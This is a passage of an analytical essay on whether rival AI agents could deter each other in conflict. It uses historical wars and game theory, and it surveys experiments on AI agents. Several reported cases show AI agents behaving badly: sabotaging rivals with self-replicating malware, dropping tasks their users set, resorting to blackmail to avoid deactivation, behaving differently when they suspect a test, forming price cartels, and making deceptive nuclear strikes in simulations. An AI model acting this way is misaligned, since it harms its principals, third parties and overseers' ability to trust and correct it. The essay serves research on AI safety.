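In the first case, the government could break the deal and probably keep everything for decades before the rebels could fight again. In the second, it would soon face another war. In the third, the rebels would accept a smaller share, and the government would gain less by taking it back.

Alder and Birch could have the same difficulty. If Alder can hurt Birch only during Birch's rare network failures, Birch has little reason to keep a promise between failures. And if both agents earn well while fighting, each has to receive more in a settlement, which gives the other more reason to break it.

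Wars between states tend to be much shorter than civil wars. *Civil War Termination* (2013) points out that states keep their armies after making peace, so each can still punish the other for breaking the deal. Rebels who disband lose that ability, and they often have to fight for all or nothing. Alder and Birch resemble states in this respect, since neither has to give up its means of retaliation to settle. Their agreements should be easier to enforce than most that end civil wars.

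### Mowing the grass

Israel spent years trying to manage Hamas and Hezbollah by punishing them repeatedly. Hamas is an Islamist Palestinian movement that took control of Gaza in 2007, and Hezbollah is an Iranian-backed movement in Lebanon. Efraim Inbar and Eitan Shamir called this approach "mowing the grass" in *Mowing the Grass* (2013). In their account, Israel assumed that force could not resolve the conflict. It held back for long periods, then struck to reduce its enemies' capabilities, expecting that it would need to strike again when they recovered.

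Some strategists hoped that the repeated blows would also have a lasting effect, which they called cumulative deterrence. The idea has roots in Israel's conflict with the Arab states. David Ben-Gurion, the country's first prime minister, thought that Israel could never permanently defeat such populous neighbours. "A last battle is not possible for us," he said. But if Israel kept winning, its neighbours might eventually stop trying to destroy it.

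*The Failure of Deterrence* (Spiegel and Avner Inbar, 2026) concludes that this worked. Its publisher, the think tank Molad, favours a political settlement. The Arab states largely gave up the aim of destroying Israel after their defeat in 1967, and in 2002 the Arab League offered to recognise it. Yet those victories did not prevent further fighting. Egypt began raids in Sinai less than a month after the 1967 war, and in 1973 it attacked to force Israel to negotiate.

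Israel hoped that each round of punishment would help convince armed groups that attacks were futile. If this was working on Hamas, the gaps between major rounds should have tended to lengthen.

| Israeli operation | End | Time until the next major round with Hamas |
|---|---|---|
| Cast Lead | January 2009 | 3 years 10 months |
| Pillar of Defense | November 2012 | 1 year 7 months |
| Protective Edge | August 2014 | 6 years 8 months |
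| Guardian of the Walls | May 2021 | 2 years 4 months |

The last interval ended on 7 October 2023, when fighters led by Hamas killed about 1,200 people in Israel. Four intervals are too few to establish a trend, but they do not show deterrence growing steadily. The long interval after 2014 was also easy to misread. Hamas mostly stayed out when Israel fought Islamic Jihad, a smaller group in Gaza, in 2019 and 2022, and many Israeli officials took this as a sign that Hamas was deterred.

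Both sides used limited means in these rounds, but the 2014 operation still killed more than 2,000 Palestinians.

In *Why Deterrence Failed on October 7, 2023?*, published in 2025 by the Israeli security institute INSS, Elli Lieberman concludes that Israel punished Hamas in the wrong way. Air strikes and brief ground operations drew Israel into a war of attrition, which suited Hamas because its fighters could retreat into tunnels and built-up areas until the prospect of casualties and pressure from abroad made Israel stop. Iron Dome, the Israeli system that shoots down rockets, made each round of fighting tolerable, so Israel put off more demanding measures.

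Lieberman thinks that to deter a group like Hezbollah, a state has to defeat the group's strategy in a ground war and then withdraw before it becomes an occupier. His best evidence is Israel's 2006 war with Hezbollah. By his account, deterrence held on the Lebanese border for 17 years after that war. Hezbollah's leader, Hassan Nasrallah, said he would not have ordered the raid that started the war if he had known how Israel would respond.

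However, Hezbollah spent several of those years fighting in Syria, which may also have kept it from fighting Israel. Lieberman's theory is also hard to test. He says deterrence failed after Israel's victories in 1967 and 1982 because Israel stayed on captured land too long, but almost any victory that fails to bring peace could be explained that way.

Spiegel and Inbar draw nearly the opposite lesson, arguing that punishment cannot make an opponent accept a situation it finds intolerable, because nobody can know how much punishment would be enough. They think enough troops along the Gaza border might have deterred the attack by making it look likely to fail, and that Israel needs a political settlement in the long run. But Lieberman describes Hamas's goal as the destruction of Israel, and a settlement would not satisfy an opponent that really has that goal.

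The war that followed was far larger than any earlier round and killed tens of thousands of Palestinians. In *1000 Days of War*, the law firm Steptoe judged that Israel had defeated Hamas as a conventional fighting force but had produced no alternative government for Gaza.

Alder and Birch could repeat the mistake that Lieberman attributes to Iron Dome. If Birch's defences stopped nine raids out of ten, Birch might tolerate the tenth and fail to notice that Alder was preparing a much larger attack. The defences would have done their job, so this would not simply be a failure of denial. Birch would have wrongly assumed that an opponent that achieves little is not trying to achieve more.

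### Lines that both sides can see

In a limited conflict, each side has to know where the other will stop. Schelling explained that enemies can work this out with little or no communication by looking for a focal point, an option that stands out so clearly that each expects the other to choose it. For example, if several people win a prize only if they all name the same positive number, they tend to choose 1.

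In war, the limits that stand out include rivers, coastlines, borders and kinds of weapon. Schelling noted that "no gas" is a simple rule, while a rule allowing some gas would have to specify how much. A limit can be somewhat arbitrary and still work if both sides recognise it.

Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* models the choice between limited and total war as a game. The table applies his numbers to Alder and Birch, with payoffs in millions of dollars.

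| | Birch holds back | Birch uses everything it has |
|---|---|---|
| **Alder holds back** | 40 each | Alder 0, Birch 30 |
| **Alder uses everything it has** | Alder 30, Birch 0 | 10 each |

Each agent does best by doing the same as the other. If *h* is the chance that Birch holds back, Alder should hold back when

*40h ≥ 30h + 10(1 − h)*

This is true if *h* is at least 50%. A conspicuous line helps by making each side more confident that the other will stop there.

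Indestructibility changes the result only if it changes the payoffs. It makes restraint safer. If Alder could recover well enough to end up with 5 instead of 0 when it alone held back, it would need only a 33% chance that Birch would hold back too. But indestructibility also makes total war less frightening. If war also left each agent with 15 instead of 10, Alder would again need a 50% chance.

In the Korean War of 1950–53, both sides fought within limits that no treaty set. American-led forces fought China as well as North Korea, but American aircraft generally did not bomb bases on the Chinese side of the Yalu River. Communist aircraft generally left American bases in Japan and the ports of South Korea alone. Neither side used nuclear weapons. China called its soldiers volunteers, and Soviet pilots flew under Chinese or North Korean markings, which let Moscow and Washington avoid acknowledging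 that they were fighting each other.

The two sides failed to agree on another line. In October 1950, China warned through the Indian ambassador that it would intervene if American troops crossed the 38th parallel, which had divided North and South Korea. The parallel was easy to recognise, but American leaders suspected that China was bluffing. Their troops crossed it, and China entered the war.

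The limits on the Korean War mainly protected the outside powers. The war killed at least two million people, most of them Koreans, and American bombing destroyed large parts of North Korea's cities. If Alder and Birch fought only on one cloud company's servers, they might likewise spare themselves while ruining the company's other customers.

### Would AI systems and people recognise the same lines?

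Goldstein argues that a war between AI systems and people would have few such lines. He considers AI systems that are about as powerful as people, have conflicting goals, and can coordinate well enough to fight. Countries spare each other's civilians partly because each has civilians of its own. But any AI system might be able to join the fighting, so there might be no AI civilians whose safety people could offer in return.

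AI systems might also have no cities or territory. Their data centres may be in human cities, where people could not bomb them without killing other people. Rules about weapons would be one-sided too. A ban on biological weapons would protect people, but these weapons pose little threat to an AI system that runs on computers.

Goldstein's point about symmetry comes from Schelling, who thought a limit was stronger if both sides could cross it in equivalent ways. If one side cannot answer an attack in kind, it has to choose a different response, which its opponent may see as an escalation.

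To make up for the missing symmetry, Goldstein suggests separating civilian from military AI systems, or giving AI systems their own territory, perhaps in Antarctica. He also borrows a 1955 idea from the physicist Leo Szilard and suggests that the two sides could publish price lists matching each human city with a particular group of computers, so that everyone would know in advance what an attacker would lose in return.

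The price list suggests a reply to his argument. The two sides do not have to own the same kinds of things if they can agree which losses count as equivalent. Agreeing would take explicit bargaining, which is harder than recognising a river, but AI systems that can reason strategically can presumably negotiate. People and AI systems would also both need electricity, so each might have a reason to spare power stations.

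In Goldstein's game, restraint remains stable whenever each side is confident enough that the other will also show restraint. Without a focal point, that confidence is harder to reach but still possible. The game therefore does not support a conclusion as strong as his warning that, without shared symmetries, such a conflict could move inescapably towards total war.

### Which lines could two AI systems share?

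Alder and Birch are much more like each other than either is like a country. Both have copies, hosts, bank accounts and a principal with employees, so each could usually answer an attack in kind. Each must also be able to see when the other has crossed a line, which is harder.

| Possible line | Would the victim notice a breach? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Do not injure people | Usually | A power cut or a failure in a ship's systems can injure people indirectly |
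| Do not damage anything physical | Usually | Faults and accidents also destroy equipment |
| Leave electricity supplies alone | Yes, though the cause may be unclear | Other customers share the grid |
| Read the rival's data but never alter it | Often not | The access that allows one may allow the other |
| Never retrain a captured copy | Probably not | The captor can do it in secret |

The first two lines look the strongest. They are simple, they separate different kinds of act rather than different amounts, and people already treat injury and physical destruction as more serious than theft. A limit of ten servers per raid, for example, would be weaker because a raid on eleven would hardly seem different.

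A rule that allows reading but not altering is just as clear in principle, but Birch could not rely on it, because if it found Alder inside its accounts, it could not tell whether Alder meant to copy bids or delete them. The ban on retraining is even harder to enforce, though it might matter most to an agent that wants its copies to keep pursuing its goal.

National borders would do less to limit the conflict than they did in Korea. Alder and Birch could agree to attack only each other's servers in Singapore and Brazil, but either could move its most valuable copies elsewhere within hours. Both countries' governments would also have good reason to object.

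If both agents ran on the same model, they might pick the same line without discussing it, much as people tend to pick the number 1. This is a conjecture, and two copies of one model might also find the same excuse for crossing the line. Their principals could avoid the guesswork by publishing a list of forbidden actions, which would become a focal point even if no court enforced it.

Speed could be a problem whatever the line. Governments in Korea usually had days or weeks to decide whether an incident was deliberate. Goldstein worries that AI systems would force people to decide faster and so make more mistakes. An agent that responded to every apparent breach within seconds could turn one faulty update into a total war. A compulsory delay before retaliation would reduce that risk, and it would weaken deterrence only slightly if the victim was sure to still be able to retaliate afterwards.

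### Where the comparison with people breaks down

Populations tire of war, and weaker opponents often rely on this. Lieberman describes Hamas's strategy as a test of how long Israeli society could endure the conflict, and North Vietnam outlasted American support for the war. Alder does not tire or grieve, but its owners might tire of paying for repairs, which could end the conflict if they were able to call Alder off. An agent without an owner might never have a reason to stop fighting.

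Leaders also change. Anwar Sadat became president of Egypt in 1970, went to war with Israel in 1973 and made peace in 1979. Alder could keep the same goal indefinitely, but its principal could replace it with a new model overnight. That might end a feud quickly or erase what Alder had learned about Birch. Lieberman thinks Egyptian leaders learned from earlier wars that Israel's threats were credible. A new model would have similar knowledge of Birch's threats only if it received Alder's records and gave them weight.

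The greatest difference is that people can end a long conflict by conquest. When Fearon's data ended, Sri Lanka had been fighting Tamil rebels for 17 years and Angola's civil war had lasted 25. Sri Lanka's army destroyed the rebels in 2009. Angola's war ended in 2002, about six weeks after government troops killed the rebel leader, Jonas Savimbi. Alder and Birch could not end a conflict in either way, so theirs could last longer than the human averages. But the hope of total victory or the fear of total defeat helped prolong many human wars, and indestructible agents would have less reason for either.

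India and Pakistan may be a closer comparison, because both have nuclear weapons and neither can realistically conquer the other. They have kept fighting since they tested those weapons in 1998, but within limits, though the limits have moved. In 1999, India ordered its air force not to cross the Line of Control, which divides the disputed region of Kashmir. In 2019, Indian aircraft bombed a site beyond Kashmir, in Pakistan itself, and in May 2025 Indian missiles hit Pakistan's most populous province during four days of fighting. Fear of nuclear war presumably helped to stop each round, and Alder and Birch would have to limit their conflict without it.

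## What have AI agents done when they came into conflict?

AI agents have hardly ever come into conflict with each other outside laboratories, so almost all the evidence about how they fight comes from experiments. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes three prominent incidents from the year to August 2026, and in all of them the agents worked together against somebody else.

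### Three agents and one program

The experiment closest to the rivalry between Alder and Birch appears in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026). Researchers gave three instances of the same Claude model a virtual machine each. All three were told to convert the same Python program, which ran on a fourth machine, but each was given a different target language. SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware* names the languages as Rust, Go and TypeScript. The instances did not know about one another at first. Researchers tested each model in 120 four-hour runs.

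All the models soon assumed that the others were deliberately obstructing them. The agents disabled one another's accounts, set up scripts that kept stopping rival programs, and disguised their own software as somebody else's. Some of the sabotage could copy itself.

Anthropic sorted the runs by how they ended. In a settlement by force, one agent locked the others out. In a settlement by passivity, all but one agent gave up. A truce required all three agents to agree. Some runs never settled.

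| Model | How the runs ended |
|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | Mostly by force or not at all, with dozens unsettled |
| Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview | Mostly settled, usually within two hours |
| Mythos 5 | 98% in a truce, usually within two hours |

Mythos 5 was less restrained than the 98% figure suggests. In some runs with Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview, the agents reversed the lockout and agreed on a truce only after one had won by force. Agents that made peace often removed their sabotage, left written apologies and asked for a human to step in.

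In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents settled the dispute with a contest over which language made the program perform best. The Rust agent looked for measures that would seem neutral but probably favour Rust. It won, and the other two gave up the tasks their users had set, although those users had not agreed to any contest and might have objected. The program could have only one language, so the agents could not split the prize, just as Alder and Birch could not split the port contract they both wanted. Here, though, the losers accepted the result instead of fighting on.

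The experiment only partly matches the case where neither side can be destroyed. Each agent ran on its own machine, so losing the fight did not delete it. But a locked-out agent could no longer work on its task, so a successful first strike could end the contest. In one run, Mythos Preview considered cutting off its rivals' access. It noted that this would be very aggressive, then weighed it against an endless struggle that would leave the program unusable. Alder cannot end its conflict with Birch this way, because Birch can always come back.

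It is also unclear whether fear of retaliation produced the truces. The agents made them after realising that the others had conflicting instructions rather than hostile intentions. Mythos Preview also expressed concern about harming "real colleagues". Alder, by contrast, would know that Birch works for a competitor and has in fact been instructed to win Alder's contracts.

### Warning a model that it may be caught

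A more direct test of deterrence is to vary the risk of punishment and see whether behaviour changes. *Agentic Misalignment Deterrence*, which found that threats against a model's engineers or other copies had no consistent effect, also varied the risk of detection. Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and R1 could each use blackmail to avoid deactivation, and the prompt gave the chance of an audit as 0, 5, 10, 50 or 95%. Harmful behaviour fell by 18 to 49 percentage points as that chance rose.

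A higher chance of an audit mainly raises *p*, the probability of punishment, in the basic condition for deterrence, *qB − k < pL*. The result suggests that these models responded to *p*, and that Birch might deter Alder more effectively by getting better at tracing raids than by threatening Alder's engineers. It does not show how large the loss *L* has to be, or whether a rival's threat would work as well as an audit by the model's own operator.

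In another condition, the researchers told the models that the scenario was a behavioural test. Opus 4 hardly changed, R1 improved somewhat, and Sonnet 4 improved as much as it did when an audit was very likely. The audit warning may therefore have worked on Sonnet 4 partly by hinting that the situation was a test.

All three models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave too well in this scenario for anyone to measure deterrence. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reports no harmful acts by four models in 48 runs of the blackmail scenario and a similar one about corporate espionage. With so few runs, the true rate could still be around 6%. The scenarios were also public by then, so the models may have recognised them.

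### Does a longer future make models more peaceful?

Researchers usually use the prisoner's dilemma to test whether a longer future discourages attacks. In this game, each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect.

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) told models that the game had a 10%, 25% or 75% chance of ending after each round. With the payoffs they used, the threat of permanent punishment makes cooperation worthwhile only if that chance is 50% or less. Google's Gemini defected more as the chance rose, as the theory predicts, but OpenAI's model kept cooperating even at 75%. These were small models from 2025 or earlier.

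*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) used a harsher game. In each period, two agents choose whether to attack or do nothing, and any attack ends the game. An agent does best by attacking while the other does nothing. Peace ranks second, mutual attack third, and doing nothing while the other attacks last. GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, a Claude Sonnet model and a Gemini model each played 20 games under each set of conditions.

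| Conditions | Games that ended in war |
|---|---|
| Two agents, unknown number of periods | 65% |
| Two agents, told there are exactly 10 periods | 100% |
| Three agents, unknown number of periods | 81% |
| Two agents that can send messages, unknown number of periods | 42.5% |

When the models knew when the game would end, every game led to war, and 60 of the 80 wars began in the first period. The models often explained this by reasoning backwards from the last period. Sonnet changed the most, from never going to war in the first set of conditions to always doing so when it knew when the game would end.

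Alder and Birch have no agreed final week, which should help them. But in the two-agent game, 51 of the 52 wars began immediately, even when the agents didn't know when the game would end. An attack ended the game, so nobody could retaliate afterwards. These agents were in the position of Schelling's gunfighters, so their high rate of war may not carry over to rivals that survive an attack.

Cooperation was much more common when players could respond to a defection and did not know when the game would end. In a 15-round prisoner's dilemma reported in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), models that did not know the number of rounds cooperated 89 to 95% of the time throughout. They could also talk to each other, so the chance to retaliate may not fully explain the difference.

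In *SODE* (2026), a prompt that stressed the long term also raised a reasoning model's score for adapting to its opponent's strategy from 0.53 to 0.80.

However, a long future does not always sustain cooperation. *The Memory Curse* (2026) reports that models cooperated less when they could recall more of the past, in games with a discount factor of 0.99. In its prisoner's dilemma, a factor of 0.5 would be high enough for the threat of permanent punishment to deter defection, so the models had a strong incentive to cooperate. Alder and Birch might have the same problem, since they could keep complete records of every raid.

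### Do models punish, and do they forgive?

Deterrence requires a victim that retaliates if attacked but not otherwise. Affonso (2026) measured both behaviors in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, a study of 25 models and 38 games. The table shows how often four of the models cooperated, given their opponent's previous move.

| Model | After the opponent cooperated | After the opponent defected |
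|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% |

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash punish defection and treat cooperative opponents better, so an opponent has good reason not to provoke them. GPT-5 Nano also punishes defection, but it treats cooperative opponents almost as badly, so they gain little by holding back. Llama treats opponents that defect slightly better than those that cooperate.

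The small difference in forgiveness between the first two models could matter a lot in a long contest. Suppose two agents each defect by mistake after 1% of the other's cooperative moves. In the long run, they will cooperate about 82% of the time if they forgive 4.5% of defections, but only about 23% of the time if they forgive 0.3%, because each mistake then sets off a much longer run of retaliation. The measured rates are rough, since Affonso ran the largest models only once against each fixed opponent in each game.

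In a prisoner's dilemma, a player retaliates by defecting, which also earns it more that round, whereas Birch would usually have to spend money to retaliate. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) covers a game closer to Birch's situation, in which players contribute to a common fund and can then pay to fine one another. Among people, the possibility of fines raises contributions in the final round by about 12 tokens. The language models did not follow this pattern. Players that contributed more received more fines, and a model that had just been fined was barely more likely to fine another player in the next round. If Birch behaved like these models, its threats to retaliate at its own expense would not be credible.

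Models may also resist exploitation at a cost to themselves. In *SODE*, when an opponent tried to extort an unequal share from reasoning models, the two sides mostly ended up close to mutual defection. That outcome is bad for both players, but it gives the extortionist little reason to try again.

### What happens when they can talk

In Chupilkin's game, letting agents exchange free, non-binding messages cut the share of games that ended in war from 65% to 42.5%. Agents could read each other's messages only from the second period onwards, and 33 of the 34 remaining wars began in the first. Yet the first period was peaceful in 47 of 80 games, compared with 29 without messages. Most of the improvement therefore came before any message had arrived, perhaps because an agent that expects to be able to talk is more willing to wait.

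Some agents used later messages to make rules. In one game, a GPT-5 agent proposed that anyone who wanted to attack should announce it one period in advance. Alder and Birch could adopt the same rule, though nothing would make them keep it. Another GPT-5 agent, however, answered a peace proposal by announcing that it was attacking.

Talking can also help for reasons unrelated to threats or promises. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) tested four small models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The models changed their action from one round to the next 63.8% of the time without messages and 18.9% of the time with them, and their average earnings were higher with messages. In one of the four games, called Harmony, the same action is best for each player whatever the other does, and both earn the most if both choose it. Even there, in 591 of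 600 games without messages, both copies of the model Qwen switched back and forth every round. No penalty could reliably deter an agent that behaves like this, because the agent is not responding to what it gains or loses.

Agents that can talk to each other may also make peace in ways that harm other people. Anthropic had groups of three to eight agents compete on price and gave them a private channel. By the third round, the agents had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. Without a direct channel, they still matched prices to the penny by watching a public list. Two freight agents might likewise stop raiding each other and overcharge their customers instead.

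In another Anthropic experiment, the agents could communicate during a repeated prisoner's dilemma, but they all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time. If Alder and Birch ran on the same model, they might both decide to break a truce on the same day.

### Simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, a simulation by Kenneth Payne of King's College London, explicit threats were followed by de-escalation 27% of the time. Opponents de-escalated after 25% of 268 nuclear actions, which ranged from putting forces on alert to using the weapons. When a model had used tactical nuclear weapons or gone further, opponents de-escalated 18% of the time.

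None of the models made a concession in 21 games, though their options ranged from a minor concession to complete surrender. When they de-escalated, they only reduced the level of violence. An opponent that never concedes is hard to coerce, though it may still be possible to deter it from starting something new.

Deadlines changed behaviour sharply. GPT-5.2 won none of its games without a deadline and 75% of those with one. Its median peak on Payne's escalation scale, where 1,000 is all-out nuclear war, rose from 175 to 900. In one game it spent 18 turns building a reputation for restraint and then launched a large nuclear attack on the next turn, just before the deadline. Claude Sonnet 4 won every game without a deadline and only a third of those with one. If Birch had watched Alder in ordinary weeks, it might badly misjudge what Alder would do when it was about to lose a contract it badly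 needed.

Credibility did not reliably prevent escalation either. When Claude played itself, each side found the other highly credible, yet they used nuclear weapons by the fourth turn and the game was over by the seventh. When GPT-5.2 played itself, the two sides also believed each other, but in 40 turns they never went beyond nuclear signalling. The outcome depended on what each side's record led the other to expect. Opponents escalated against GPT-5.2 because they believed it would hold back.

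Some of this may come from the prompts, which described the leaders' personalities and in some cases included a warning that a model's opportunity might not come again. Each deadline belonged to a particular scenario, so other features of that scenario may have contributed to the change. Also, 18 of the 21 games ended with one side knocked out, which cannot happen to Alder or Birch.

### Calculation or imitation?

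A threat influences an agent that weighs gains against losses, but it may have much less effect on one that repeats a pattern from its training, whether that pattern comes from human writing or from the developer's later adjustments.

Affonso's results show that training strongly affects cooperation. Under the same rules and payoffs, cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. A model's developer predicted its cooperation better than its size or reasoning ability did. Rates also changed between generations, falling from 50% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano among OpenAI's small models and rising from 8% to 57% among Google's Flash models.

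Nobody can punish a defection in the last round of a game of known length, so that round helps show whether an agent cooperates only to avoid retaliation. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time up to the ninth round and never in the tenth, which is consistent with that motive. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the tenth round, compared with 10 to 20% for people. Affonso suggests that Opus may value cooperation for its own sake, but it may also just not reason ahead about the last round. An agent like Opus may hold back without the deterrence that an agent like Gemini 3 Pro needs.

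A change in training can quickly undo such restraint. Anderson reports that after Anthropic trained Claude to resist hostile agents, Claude began to lie, form illegal cartels and threaten its rivals in a simulated business competition. Anthropic blamed this training and some business-specific training. When Anthropic left both out of the training for Opus 4.8, the behaviour disappeared.

Even a model that changes its play at the right moment may be repeating its training data. Textbooks explain why players should defect when they know which round is the last, and the models in Chupilkin's game used the textbook term, "backward induction". Payne and Alloui-Cros tried to make recall less useful by varying the chance of the game ending and adding an opponent that moved at random. They also analysed nearly 32,000 explanations written by the models and concluded that the reasoning in them influenced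 the models' choices. But they used the standard payoffs, so recall alone could still explain the results, though their design makes that less likely.

The audit study is clearer evidence that the agents were calculating, because only the stated probability of an audit changed in the story. The word "audit" may have its own associations, but those would not explain why harmful behaviour fell as the probability rose.

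Birch has to deter whichever model Alder is running at the time, and a replacement may respond differently to threats. If the new model were publicly available, Birch could test it in simulated disputes, though the model might behave differently if it recognised the test.
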